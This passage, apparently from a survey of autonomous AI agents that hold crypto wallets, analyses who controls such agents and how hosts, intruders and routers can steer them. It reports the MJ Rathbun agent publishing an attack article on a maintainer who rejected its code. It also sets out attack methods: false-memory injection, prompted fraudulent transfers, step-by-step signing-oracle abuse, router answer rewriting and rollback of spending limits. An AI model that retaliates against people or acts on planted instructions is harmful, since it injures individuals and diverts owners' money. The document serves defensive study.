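With the other signs gone, the shutdown became the main evidence for the method, but the revised version contradicts itself about which accounts returned first. Li writes in one place that it was the human-influenced accounts, and in another that the regular agents resumed posting before people re-engaged, because they needed no manual reconfiguration. Li acknowledges having no accounts of known type to test the method on, and warns that errors may remain because the work was hurried and relied heavily on AI tools.

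Better statistics would not fully solve the problem. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that nobody can tell from a single post whether an agent acted by itself, because a private instruction from its owner could have produced the same text at the same time. They make a partial exception for an agent that reacts to an unforeseen event faster than a person could have typed an instruction. Such an agent probably acted alone, but a slow reaction proves nothing. A platform could also settle some cases by publishing its agents' instructions.

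Writing style does not help with this question either, because it can identify an account but not the person who may have been steering it. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a program used style to match texts to the right account 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, compared with 45.8% on Reddit.

### Changing an agent through its memory

An owner or host can also steer an agent without sending it any instruction, by changing what it remembers. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, call the text that the model receives before each step the context, and write it as

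c = (p, d, k, h),

where p is the user's request, d is incoming data, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the history of past interactions. The model M turns the context into probabilities for the possible next actions. If somebody replaces h with a false history, the same M produces different probabilities, with no change to the model or the program code.

Patlan and colleagues tried this on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the language model, so the model can't reveal them, but it still decides when to make a payment. The framework also stored conversations with all users on all platforms in one database and used them as context. In one test the researchers planted a false record through a chat on Discord. When a user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attackers' address.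 In another test they altered an agent's database directly, as a host could. The user then made a normal request naming a recipient, but the test payment went to the attackers.

They then built a benchmark to measure how often such attacks succeed. It has 564 attack cases and 135 tasks, most with several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order. They put the same core text either into data that the agent looked up or into a simulated memory. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

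Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks through outside data almost never succeeded, but 55.1% of attacks through memory succeeded even on the most advanced model. Telling the agent to beware of harmful instructions, or to ask the user before any payment, worked well against planted data but much less well against planted memories. Patlan and colleagues think false memories are more effective because they blend into a history the agent trusts.

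All four models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. Patlan and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, then tested it with 121 attacks on simpler, single-step tasks. Training cut the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. This is a promising defence against a stranger on Discord, but a host can replace the trained model with an untrained one. Patlan and colleagues also recommend integrity checks on stored memory, but a host can bypass these too if they run on the host's machine.

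### Truth Terminal and ai16z

People were arguing about who spoke for an agent before Moltbook. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a language-model bot with an account on X, became known for its philosophical posts. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it 50,000 dollars in bitcoin. Patlan and colleagues put its portfolio at 37.5 million dollars that December and describe it as an autonomous agent, but its developer, Andy Ayrey, ran it and has said he reviewed its posts before they went out.

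ai16z, an online investment collective whose name plays on that of Andreessen's firm, created ElizaOS after Truth Terminal's success. One of its best-known agents imitated Andreessen himself. According to Patlan and colleagues, bots built with ElizaOS together managed more than 25 million dollars. Each has a character file, a description of its personality that goes to the model as an instruction. The people who run the agent write this file and can change it whenever they like. So can an intruder, and Patlan and colleagues mention a case in which attackers altered character files to make agents promote fraudulent tokens.

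A follower of such an agent sees its posts on X and its payments on the blockchain. A post shows that somebody had access to the account, and a payment shows that somebody had the signing key, but neither shows whether a language model chose the words or the trade. Followers of Truth Terminal likewise had to take Ayrey's word for how much he intervened.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and an article of about 1,100 words attacking him appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduced the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his website, The Shamblog. The operator had set up the agent on OpenClaw as a "social experiment" and mostly sent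 it replies of five to ten words. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In one clause the operator says they *did* tell the agent what to say, but this is probably a typing error for "did not".

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", the instruction "Don't stand down", and an invitation for the agent to update the file itself. The operator claims not to know when some of the combative lines appeared, and says that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If that is true, even the operator doesn't know who wrote some of the instructions the agent was following.

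Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the article on its own. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% to a person pretending to be an agent. He supports the first explanation by citing 59 hours of continuous activity, long posts in quick succession and factual errors typical of a language model. The operator's statement, by contrast, has spelling mistakes and a different type of apostrophe. But the operator could have sent the agent messages at any time during those 59 hours and may have invented the SOUL.md file. The agent's blog carried a copy of the file that lacked only the last few lines, but the operator could post there too, so the copy is hardly independent evidence.

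For the 5%, Shambaugh cites the Tsinghua study's estimate that people masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. The study's figure covers only the accounts that could be classified. In the revised version, 54.8% of these were irregular, which is fewer than one in ten of all the accounts in the data.

Activity logs might settle the matter, but Shambaugh has none beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The operator could edit any logs on their own machine. The companies that supplied the models may have records, but the operator had switched between several so that no single company saw all of the agent's activity. An outsider therefore can't confirm or refute the operator's account. A proof of authorship like VeriTrade's would help only if the operator had set it up beforehand and it covered the instructions to the agent as well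 as the model's answers.

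## The aixbt theft and the custody of an agent's keys

Anyone who can give an agent instructions may also be able to make it send money. The agent aixbt comments on cryptocurrency markets on X and had its own wallet. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, at 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025 an intruder reportedly got into the dashboard that aixbt's team used to control the agent. The intruder queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, then worth about 106,200 dollars.

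0rxbt, the pseudonymous person who oversees aixbt, called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anybody had manipulated the agent, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys. The Block suspected that the thief had manipulated the agent through social media posts. The date and approximate sum are well supported, but no detailed technical report existed when the article appeared, so the explanation of how the theft happened depends on the team's word. The team had some interest in its version, because holders of aixbt's token might worry more about an agent that could be manipulated than about a poorly secured dashboard.

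In both versions the thief gave the agent an order and the agent used its own key to pay. Nothing suggests that the thief had a copy of the key. The security firm Zealynx describes a similar loss on 4 May 2026, when a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok lost tokens worth 150,000 to 180,000 dollars. The programs that moved the tokens had no bug, but somebody had persuaded the agent to order the transfer.

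### How a protected key becomes a signing oracle

An obvious response to theft is to put the key where nobody can copy it, such as a TEE or a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and gives out only signatures. Suppose the trading agent's key is in such a device, while the rest of the agent still runs on the cloud company's server. A malicious host can then take the money as follows:

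1. The host finds the credential with which the agent's program identifies itself to the device. The program needs it for every trade, so it is in the server's memory.
2. The host writes a payment of 50,000 dollars to its own account and submits it with this credential. It could also add a false line to the agent's memory file and let the agent submit the payment.
3. The device checks the credential, which is genuine.
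4. The device signs the payment internally and returns the signature.
5. The host sends the signed payment to the blockchain, which accepts it like any other payment by the agent.

The money is gone even though the key never left the device. A device that signs whatever an attacker gets it to accept, without ever revealing its key, is called a *signing oracle*.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured how much the hardware helps by itself. They planted instructions in documents read by agents on three language models. In 36 runs, the instructions were to read out a private key. The agents did so eight times when the key was in an ordinary file, but they can't do this with a hardware key because there is no file to read. In another 108 runs, the instructions were to sign the wrong document. The agents did so 18 times, although they couldn't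 read the key.

Sambrook and Sovio propose that the operator register a hash of the right document before the agent starts, so that the system refuses to sign anything else. None of the attacks succeeded with this check in place, but it requires somebody to know in advance what the agent should sign. When the agent was free to choose what to sign, Sambrook and Sovio had a second language model judge each request, and it approved all 264. Only requiring a human to confirm such signatures stopped the attacks.

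A trading agent is always in this position, since nobody can register its orders in advance. Sambrook and Sovio also assume an honest operating system, but a malicious host could register the hash of the payment it wants.

### Model routers that rewrite answers

A thief may not need access to the server or the dashboard. Many agents reach their language model through a router, a service that passes requests on to various model providers. People use routers because they are cheaper or more convenient, or because they can't buy access directly in their country. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider, so the router handles every message in readable form. Although the router doesn't host the agent, it can change the model's reply from "hold" to "send 2,000 dollars to this address". The agent will then sign the payment as if the model had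 chosen it.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and executed the commands that came back. They also let the routers see passwords for Amazon's cloud service AWS and the key to an Ethereum wallet, which they had planted as bait. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a commentary on the full study, breaks the results down:

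| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the model's answers | 1 | 8 |
| Inserted it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the planted AWS passwords | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than 50 dollars. Chaofan Shou, one of the study's authors, said in an X post quoted in MetaTrader's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* that 26 routers were malicious and that one had taken 500,000 dollars from a client's wallet. The 26 are apparently the nine that inserted code plus the 17 that misused passwords. The study's abstract mentions only the planted wallet, and the larger loss remains unconfirmed.

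Testing a router before use offers limited protection. One of the malicious routers attacked only after the first 50 requests. Another attacked only agents that ran commands without asking their user, and only on projects in two programming languages. A harmless router may also pass traffic on to a malicious one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other services soon sent their customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running commands without asking its user.

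The results are weak evidence about routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers that accept credit cards or PayPal and offer newer models. They screened 3,332 answers and confirmed no malicious insertion, though four routers returned commands to use tools when the request had forbidden this. The two studies are compatible, because if 9 in 428 routers everywhere were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent simple, separate requests, which gave a thief little reason to act.

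A router can itself run in a TEE. Xie, Wu and colleagues built one, described in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), whose operator cannot read or alter the messages but can still make requests fail and see their length and timing. Liu and colleagues would prefer the model provider to sign each answer so that the agent could detect changes, but they knew of no major provider that did so. Such a signature would not protect passwords in the agent's requests, because the router sees the requests before the provider does.

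### Four ways to keep the key

The simplest design, used in the running example, leaves the key in the agent's own files, where the host can copy it. Sambrook and Sovio note that password vaults help only partly, because the key still enters ordinary memory when the agent uses it. Outsiders can exploit this design too. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for running a router, collected credentials and wallets in March 2026.

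*A key in a TEE* stays out of the host's reach as long as the hardware withstands attack, but people with physical access to the machine have sometimes broken such hardware. Remote attestation lets the investor check which signing program the TEE runs. If that program contains rules, such as a list of permitted recipients, the host can obtain only signatures that comply with them. This protection also depends on how the keys are stored. In *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), by the wallet maker MetaMask, the agent identifies itself with an "agent key", and the TEE holds the separate account key that controls the money. But the agent key also encrypts the copy of the account key stored in a database outside the TEE. As MetaMask describes the design, a host with access to both the agent and the database could decrypt the account key and ignore the rules.

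A host can defeat a spending limit inside a TEE by rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the TEE's records. If the agent has already spent its daily limit of 2,000 dollars and the host restores that morning's record, the TEE will allow another 2,000. Ethereum IPTF, which publishes designs for financial institutions, therefore calls for protection against rollback and for an anchor outside the machine. It also notes that the operator of a single TEE can stop all signing.

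*Threshold signing* splits the key among several parties. A straight line gives a simple way to split a secret among three parties so that any two can recover it. If the secret is 12 and the line is *y* = 12 + 5*x*, the parties receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two parties can draw the line through their points and read off 12 at *x* = 0. One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the *y*-axis anywhere. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and arithmetic with remainders, and they let the parties produce a signature without ever reassembling the secret.

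*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, proposes running copies of the agent on several servers and having them agree on each transaction and sign it jointly. If signing requires two of three key shares, one malicious host can neither pay itself nor freeze the account. This holds only if the servers have different hosts, since a cloud company that rents out all three has all three shares. The copies also need independent sources of information. If they all receive instructions through the same dashboard, as aixbt did, an intruder who gets into that dashboard can make all of them sign.

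*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes a variant of threshold signing in which one party is a service that checks every transaction against a set of rules. The service has a veto if no signature is possible without its share. Threshold signing also slows transactions. With five parties, it takes four to five seconds per signature, according to MetaMask.

The fourth design, *a smart-contract account*, puts the rules into the account. A smart contract is a program that every computer in a blockchain network runs, so the agent's host can't alter it or rewind its records. Crossmint's *The AI Agent Wallet Problem* (2025) recommends giving such an account two keys. With one, the agent can act only within the rules. With the other, the owner can stop the agent, withdraw the money and change the rules. Crossmint sells such wallets, but the separation makes sense whoever sells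 the wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also argues that spending caps and lists of approved recipients should be as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's software misbehaves.

| Custody | What a malicious host can still do |
|---|---|
| Key in the agent's files | Take everything, from anywhere, at any time |
| Key in a TEE | Get signatures on anything the TEE's rules allow, reset limits by rollback unless something outside prevents it, stop all signing |
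| Threshold signing | Refuse its own share, and feed false information to the other parties if they rely on it |
| Smart-contract account | Spend up to the limits, make any permitted trade, stop the agent until the owner steps in |

The designs can be combined, and Crossmint recommends keeping the agent's key for a smart-contract account in a TEE. But a TEE or threshold signing without rules would probably not have saved aixbt's ether, because the request to sign came from the agent.

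### What a daily limit saves

Suppose the investor's 50,000 dollars are in a smart-contract account that lets the agent pay out at most 2,000 dollars a day. A malicious host starts stealing, and the investor discovers this after three days and blocks the agent's key. If *B* is the balance, *c* the daily limit and *d* the number of days until the key is blocked, the greatest possible loss is

*L* = min(*B*, *c* × *d*) = min(50,000, 2,000 × 3) = 6,000 dollars.

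She keeps at least 44,000 dollars, whereas a host with the bare key could have taken everything in the first minute. The same limit would have cut aixbt's first-day loss from about 106,200 dollars to 2,000.

The result depends on how the contract counts days. If the allowance renews at midnight, a host that begins at 23:00 can use four allowances within 72 hours and take 8,000 dollars. A limit that applies to any 24-hour period avoids this. The contract must also count every way of moving money out of the account, including giving someone else permission to withdraw it later.

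Early discovery matters as much as a low limit. If nobody notices the theft for 25 days, the host can take the whole 50,000 dollars without exceeding the limit. The investor can't rely on the operator's reports to reveal the theft, since a malicious operator would be the one writing them. She needs an alert that reads the public blockchain directly and runs on a machine the host doesn't control.

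### Losing money through permitted trades

A limit on payments does not cover trades, which swap one asset in the account for another. Suppose an accomplice of the host owns little-known tokens with a market value of $1 each and offers them for $4 each. If the host makes the agent buy 500, the agent pays $2,000 for tokens worth $500, and the accomplice gains $1,500. The account's record shows an ordinary purchase on an approved exchange.

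The firm will probably apply the daily limit only to money that leaves the account, because an agent that may trade only 2,000 dollars a day with an account of 50,000 is of little use. The limit then doesn't stop the host from spending the whole balance on 12,500 overpriced tokens in one afternoon, which loses the investor 37,500 dollars. If the limit applied to purchases too, three days of this would cost the investor at most 4,500 dollars.

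Thieves have used this method against ordinary trading accounts. In October 2022, customers of 3Commas, a company that runs trading bots on people's exchange accounts, found trades they had not ordered. 3Commas' *Update on investigation into API keys and attacks on exchanges* describes how the attackers drained balances with "counter-trades". According to ForkLog, the attackers offered rarely traded assets at high prices from their own accounts, then made the victims' accounts buy them. 3Commas at first denied that the access keys had leaked from its systems. Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak* reports that the company's co-founder later confirmed that keys published by a hacker were genuine.

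In 2025, intruders hijacked Japanese brokerage accounts on a larger scale. They usually sold the shares in a victim's account and used the proceeds to buy shares in small companies, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Japanese Account Hijackers Make $2bn+ of Illegal Trades*. Anyone who had bought the same shares earlier could then sell them at an inflated price (Claims Journal, *Hackers Manipulate Markets in $700 Million Illicit Trading Spree*, 2025). By June the agency knew of 7,139 illegal transactions, and illegal sales had brought in 571 billion yen, according to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*. That figure is the value of the shares sold, not the victims' loss, because the victims still owned whatever the intruders had bought. The thief was not known to be a host in either case, but a host could do the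 same with less effort because it already has access to the account.

Better rules can reduce the damage. The contract might permit only widely traded coins and reject any price more than 1% worse than an independent reference price. An accomplice then gains at most 1% per trade, but the host can repeat the trade. If the host traded the whole balance 60 times at a 1% loss, the account would fall from 50,000 dollars to about 27,400 (50,000 × 0.99⁶⁰). The loss of 22,600 dollars is almost four times what the host could have taken in direct payments.

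The contract therefore also needs a limit on turnover, the total value of all trades in a day. With a price tolerance *s*, a daily turnover limit *T* and *d* days until discovery, the accomplice can gain at most

*s* × *T* × *d* = 0.01 × 50,000 × 3 = 1,500 dollars.

Together with the 6,000 dollars in payments, this limits the theft to 7,500 dollars. The calculation assumes that the host can't influence the reference price, which is plausible for bitcoin but not for a token that hardly anyone trades. It also leaves out losses from bad investments at fair prices. A host that wants to harm the investor can have the agent buy a coin the day before an expected fall, and this can't be identified as an attack by checking prices.

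### What limits cost, and who can change them

A contract can't distinguish a thief's orders from the agent's, so any limit on one also restricts the other. Suppose the firm does apply the limit of 2,000 dollars a day to trades, and the market falls sharply. The agent can sell only 4% of the original balance on the first day and, calculated at the old prices, needs 25 days to sell everything. A daily turnover limit of 50,000 dollars would let it sell the whole account once, but then it couldn't buy back in until the next day. Some transactions need no limit, such as payments to the investor's own address, because a thief gains nothing from them.

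Human approval for unusual transactions allows looser limits, but somebody has to be available when the agent tries to trade. Sambrook and Sovio warn of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop reading them. This is a serious problem for trading, where the person approving an order may know less about it than the agent does. The investor can easily spot an unfamiliar recipient, but she may not know whether four dollars is a reasonable price for a token she has never heard of.

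The limits are also only as secure as the procedure for changing them. If the firm can raise the daily limit from the dashboard that controls the agent, an intruder who gets into that dashboard can raise it to 50,000 dollars before making the first payment. In Ethereum IPTF's design, the operator loads the rules into the TEE, and a registry, which can be on a blockchain, records a hash of them. The investor can tell from the hash that the rules have changed, but may not find out until the money has been taken.

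Crossmint requires the owner's key to authorise changes, and that key can be on the owner's phone or in a separate wallet. This protects the investor if she is the owner and she keeps the key off the server. The firm may want to hold the owner's key so it can adjust the agent without asking her each time. She would then still be protected from the cloud company, but not from the firm, which is also a host.

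One compromise is to let the firm propose higher limits that take effect only after a delay, while reductions apply at once. The delay has to be longer than the time the investor needs to notice and object. If she checks the account every three days, a two-day delay could let a higher limit take effect before she sees it, while a week-long delay gives her at least two chances to stop it. The firm would then have to wait a week to use a higher limit for a legitimate trade.

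## tee_hee_he, an agent given sole control of its accounts

Spending rules limit how much a host can steal, but they don't show who is behind an agent's posts. Followers of Truth Terminal had to take its developer's word for who wrote its posts. In October 2024, people from Nous Research, a developer of open language models, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research group Flashbots, tried to offer proof instead. They set up an agent with its own X account, @tee_hee_he, and Ethereum wallet. The account's password and the wallet's key were inside a TEE, so even the makers couldn't post or spend in the agent's name.

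Nous Research called the doubt about whether earlier agents acted on their own the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Nobody can check whether a developer has kept a promise to forget a password, so the agent had to replace the password with one that no person had seen.

The agent was a simple program that posted every 30 minutes. Its code, memory and credentials were in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and it sent prompts to a language model hosted elsewhere.

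### Taking over the accounts

An operator who wanted to keep posting secretly in the agent's name, while followers believed it acted alone, could try adding a line to the program before the machine loads it, so that it publishes any text they send. But the extra line would change the hashes that the machine records of what it loads. The operator also can't log in later and alter the running program, because the virtual machine has no administrator login.

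The processor then signs a statement, known as a quote, that contains the hashes. The operator could write a false statement containing the honest program's hashes but could not sign it, because the signature depends on a key belonging to the manufacturer, Intel. The quote also shows whether the machine's firmware is up to date, because the operator could otherwise choose a machine with a known security hole.

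Next, the program generates the wallet key inside the TEE, and its code contains no instruction to send the key anywhere. If the operator supplied the key instead, they could keep a copy and spend the ether later.

The X account was harder to hand over, since people had used it before and X offers several ways back into an account without the password. The program began with email, because whoever reads an account's email can usually reset its password. The makers gave it the login for an account at the email provider Cock.li. It checked that this account had no recovery options and changed the password. Then it opened X in a browser inside the TEE, changed the password there too, and made the Cock.li address the account's email address. It also closed the remaining ways in:

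| What a cheating operator might keep | How it would help | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The old X password | Log in as before | Replaces it with one generated in the TEE |
| The old email address | Request a password reset by email | Replaces it with the Cock.li address |
| A linked phone number | Request a reset by text message | Deletes the number |
| A browser that is still logged in | Post without any password | Ends all existing sessions |
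| A connected app | Post through the app's access token | Disconnects all apps |

The browser's traffic passes through the host's network, so the host could also try to direct the program to an imitation of X, where changing the password would not affect the real account. The browser should detect that the imitation lacks X's certificate, but this check fails if the attacker obtains a false certificate, as somebody did for jabber.ru.

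The program then requests a quote that contains the name of the X account. According to Nous Research, it can obtain such a quote only after it has taken exclusive control. If the quote came earlier, the operator could cut the power before the program deleted the phone number, and would then have a genuine quote for an account they could still get into.

ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* reports that the agent's first post gave its wallet address. A follower could therefore get from the quote to the account and then to the wallet.

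### What outsiders could check

The agent ran on Dstack, a framework that the company Phala helped develop for running ordinary server programs in TEEs. According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, an outsider has to establish that the hardware is genuine, that it started from a known operating system without a back door, and that this system loaded only the right program.

Intel's signature establishes the first point, provided nobody else can produce it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) mentions researchers who combined several firmware flaws in AMD's first comparable processors to extract the signing secret, which allowed them to forge quotes.

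For the other points, the outsider compares hashes in the quote with hashes of published files. One of the values in the quote is a log to which the machine can add entries but from which it can't remove any. The log value *R* starts at zero, and each new entry *x* changes it to

*R*_new = SHA-384(*R*_old ‖ *x*),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. In tee_hee_he's case there were three entries, for the operating system's files, the application and a certificate. Anyone who has the three entries can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the signed value. If the operator had logged a fourth entry and then left it out of the published list, the results would differ.

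The application's entry was the hash of a configuration file, which specified the software package to run and its settings. The makers could not publish this file because it also contained passwords for outside services. Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof showed that a file with the right hash named the right package in the expected place.

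But the proof covers only that one line of the file. If the file had also started a second program, or started the right one with different arguments, the proof would still have succeeded. Nothing suggests the makers did this, but followers had to trust them about the rest of the file.

Nous Research claimed that anyone could reproduce the measurement from the public code. Phala conceded that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could inspect the finished image, but they could not build an identical copy from the published source code to confirm that the image came from it. According to Phala's timeline, the makers released the code only at 7:19 pm Pacific time, three hours after announcing the agent.

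### The return of control after seven days

The makers limited the agent's independence to one week. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials in its debug log so that a human administrator could recover the account or give it to another agent. Phala dates the launch to 29 October 2024, so the credentials were due to be released on 5 November. At one post every half hour, the agent could publish at most 336 posts that week.

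Without this release, a crash might have locked everyone out of the account permanently, because the email address had no recovery option either. Nous Research mentions only the account credentials, so it is unclear whether the wallet key would ever have been released.

If the program relied on the machine's ordinary clock, the host might have been able to set it forward and receive the password before the week was up. Hohl's 1998 list of attacks a host can make includes giving false answers about the time. Nous Research does not explain how the program measured the seven days.

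*TEE hardened autonomous agent wallet with Simplicity pre execution* (2026) describes a design for an agent that holds bitcoin. If the TEE fails, a group of human administrators can take over the money after 144 Bitcoin blocks, or about 24 hours, provided a set number of them agree. For tee_hee_he, by contrast, an administrator was to receive the account credentials on a fixed date, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

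Little is known about what happened to tee_hee_he after the week. *TEE.CEO*, a later post on Flashbots' forum about another bot, describes that bot as running alongside tee_hee_he on Intel's protected hardware. This suggests that tee_hee_he, or a successor, was still running, but it doesn't show who had the password by then.

The original quote doesn't show whether the agent still has sole control, because after the release its signature remains valid and it still contains the account's name. A follower who checked it in December 2024 could conclude that the agent had sole control, although people might have been posting for a month. Nous Research had announced the seven-day limit in its post, but a follower who looked only at the quote would not have learned of it. To restore exclusive control, the program would have to change the password again and obtain a new quote, preferably one containing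 a recent random number from the person checking, to show that the quote is new.

### What the design left with others

X could suspend the account or block automated posting at any time, and the TEE could not prevent this. The email provider, Cock.li, was another risk. Email providers can normally read incoming messages, so a dishonest employee could request a password reset from X and intercept the link. Nous Research had considered running an email server inside the TEE, which would have removed this risk, but chose Cock.li because its password page was easy to automate.

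The agent got the text of its posts from a language model through OpenRouter, the kind of service that can rewrite a model's answers. Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. The quote therefore showed that a certain program had published a post, but not that a language model had written it. Omega, a design for running a whole agent in protected hardware, is one attempt to solve this problem.

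The host could still switch off the machine. Nous Research admitted that the makers could "pull the power plug", since there was only one machine, and Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's own description, *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, lists this single point of failure among the limits. The makers could also have silenced the agent by cancelling one of the passwords they had supplied for outside services. Whoever held the machine might also have attacked the hardware physically. Phala wrote that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with the agent, but Asad and colleagues cite later attacks, such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that contradict such a broad claim.

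Finally, people wrote the program and the prompt, and a quote doesn't show whether either is any good. If the published code had contained a rule to repeat whatever appeared on a certain website, the hardware would still have signed the code's hash. The website's owner could have dictated the agent's posts without knowing its password.

The limits of a quote also mattered to investors. According to Phala, a stranger created a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the announcement, and ChainCatcher reports that its value passed $40 million within six hours. Phala argued that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent and the token had no connection. The attestation could show that the agent's program had not created the token, but not whether anyone behind the program owned any of it.

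### Why updates undo the protection

For a week, nobody could repair tee_hee_he. If it had begun to post other users' private messages, its makers could have stopped it, but they couldn't have corrected its code and let it continue. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), a study based on interviews with developers of such agents, warns that protecting an agent from outside interference can increase the harm from flawed decisions. An agent that runs for years will also need routine changes, for instance when a provider withdraws the model it uses.

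But an update can give the host its powers back. Suppose the firm in the running example puts its trading agent in a TEE, and the investor checks the code before she deposits her 50,000 dollars. A month later the firm installs a new version with one extra line that sends the signing key to the firm. The hardware signs the new version's hash just as it signed the old version's. If the new version can use the old version's key, the TEE has failed to keep that key from the firm. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes this kind of swap, of a harmless program for a malicious one, as a weakness of existing TEE platforms.

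Their remedy is to separate the key from the machine. A key service running on several computers keeps the secrets, and a smart contract governs which versions of a program may run. The service hands over the keys only if a machine's quote shows that it is running an approved version. The firm can still write and start a malicious version, but that version can't sign anything. The separation also lets the agent move to another machine if its hardware turns out to be insecure, whereas conventional TEEs encrypt stored data with a key tied to one processor.

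This makes the key service a target. Zhou and colleagues built two versions of it. In the simpler one, every computer in the service has the complete root key, from which it derives all the others. The service can keep running if only one computer survives, but a break-in at any of them exposes every key. The other version splits the root key so that a set number of computers must cooperate, as in threshold signing.

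The firm's power over the agent now depends on who can add a version to the approved list. If only the firm can, the investor is no better off than before. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said his company offers three arrangements: a single key, several signers, or a vote under rules on a blockchain.

### Delays, votes and joint approval

*A time delay* works as it does for higher spending limits. The firm can propose any version of the code, but it takes effect only after, say, three days. If the investor distrusts the new code, she can withdraw her money in that time, but she or somebody she trusts has to be able to read the code. A follower of an agent on X has nothing to withdraw and can only stop believing the posts. The delay also applies to urgent repairs, so thieves who are already exploiting a flaw can continue for another three days, and publishing the repair may show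 others where the flaw is.

*A vote* gives the decision to a larger group, typically the holders of a token, so no single developer can change the agent secretly. But if each token counts as one vote, a thief can buy control. Suppose an agent manages 50 million dollars and the tokens needed to win a vote cost 5 million. A thief could buy them, approve a malicious version and empty the account at a large profit, unless a delay gave depositors time to withdraw their money. Many holders will also lack the expertise or patience to examine a code change, so they may approve whatever the developers recommend.

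*Joint approval* by several named signers is quicker and puts the decision in the hands of people who can examine the code. Phala's documentation suggests that at least two thirds of the signers should agree, for example four out of six, followed by a delay of 24 to 72 hours. If a thief had a 5% chance of obtaining any one signer's key, and these chances were independent, the chance of obtaining at least four of the six would be

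15 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95² + 6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.00009,

or about one in 11,600. With a single key it would be one in 20.

The chances are rarely independent. If all six signers work for the firm, one instruction from its management or one court order may be enough. Including the investor or an outside auditor would help, but each additional party can also cause delay. If three of the six lose their keys, nobody can update the agent again.

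Lit Protocol, which runs a key management service for software developers, uses joint approval for every new version of its code. According to its *upgrade governance*, a group of signers first approves a blockchain transaction that adds the version's hash to the approved list, and somebody then has to install that version on the servers. If an employee installs an unapproved version, the program gets no keys, and signers who approve a malicious version still need somebody to install it. The company says that no single party can change the code. This protects customers from one dishonest employee, but not from an agreement between enough signers and whoever installs the software.

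Approving the code may not be enough if the firm can change the agent's settings separately. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a post on Flashbots' forum, treats who controls an application's configuration as a governance question, along with who controls its releases. For a language-model agent, the configuration may include the prompt. A firm that can change "invest cautiously" to "buy this token" can redirect the agent without releasing a new version, so the signers have to approve the prompt too.

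The signers must also be able to remove versions from the list. Suppose version 1 has a flaw that lets an attacker read the signing key, and version 2 fixes it. If both remain approved, a malicious host can restart the agent with version 1, receive the key from the key service and exploit the flaw. Ritual, a company that builds blockchain infrastructure for autonomous agents, concludes in *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* that a system is not secure if nobody can withdraw its old versions. But signers who can withdraw versions can also stop the agent, because if they remove the only approved version, the agent cannot get its keys the next time it restarts.

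## Omega, a design for running a whole agent in protected hardware

tee_hee_he's program and passwords were in protected hardware, but its language model ran elsewhere, so the service in between could have rewritten its posts. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a research prototype that also protects the model, the agent's stored memory and its dealings with tools and other agents. They designed it for cloud servers that run many agents at once.

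### What a whole agent needs

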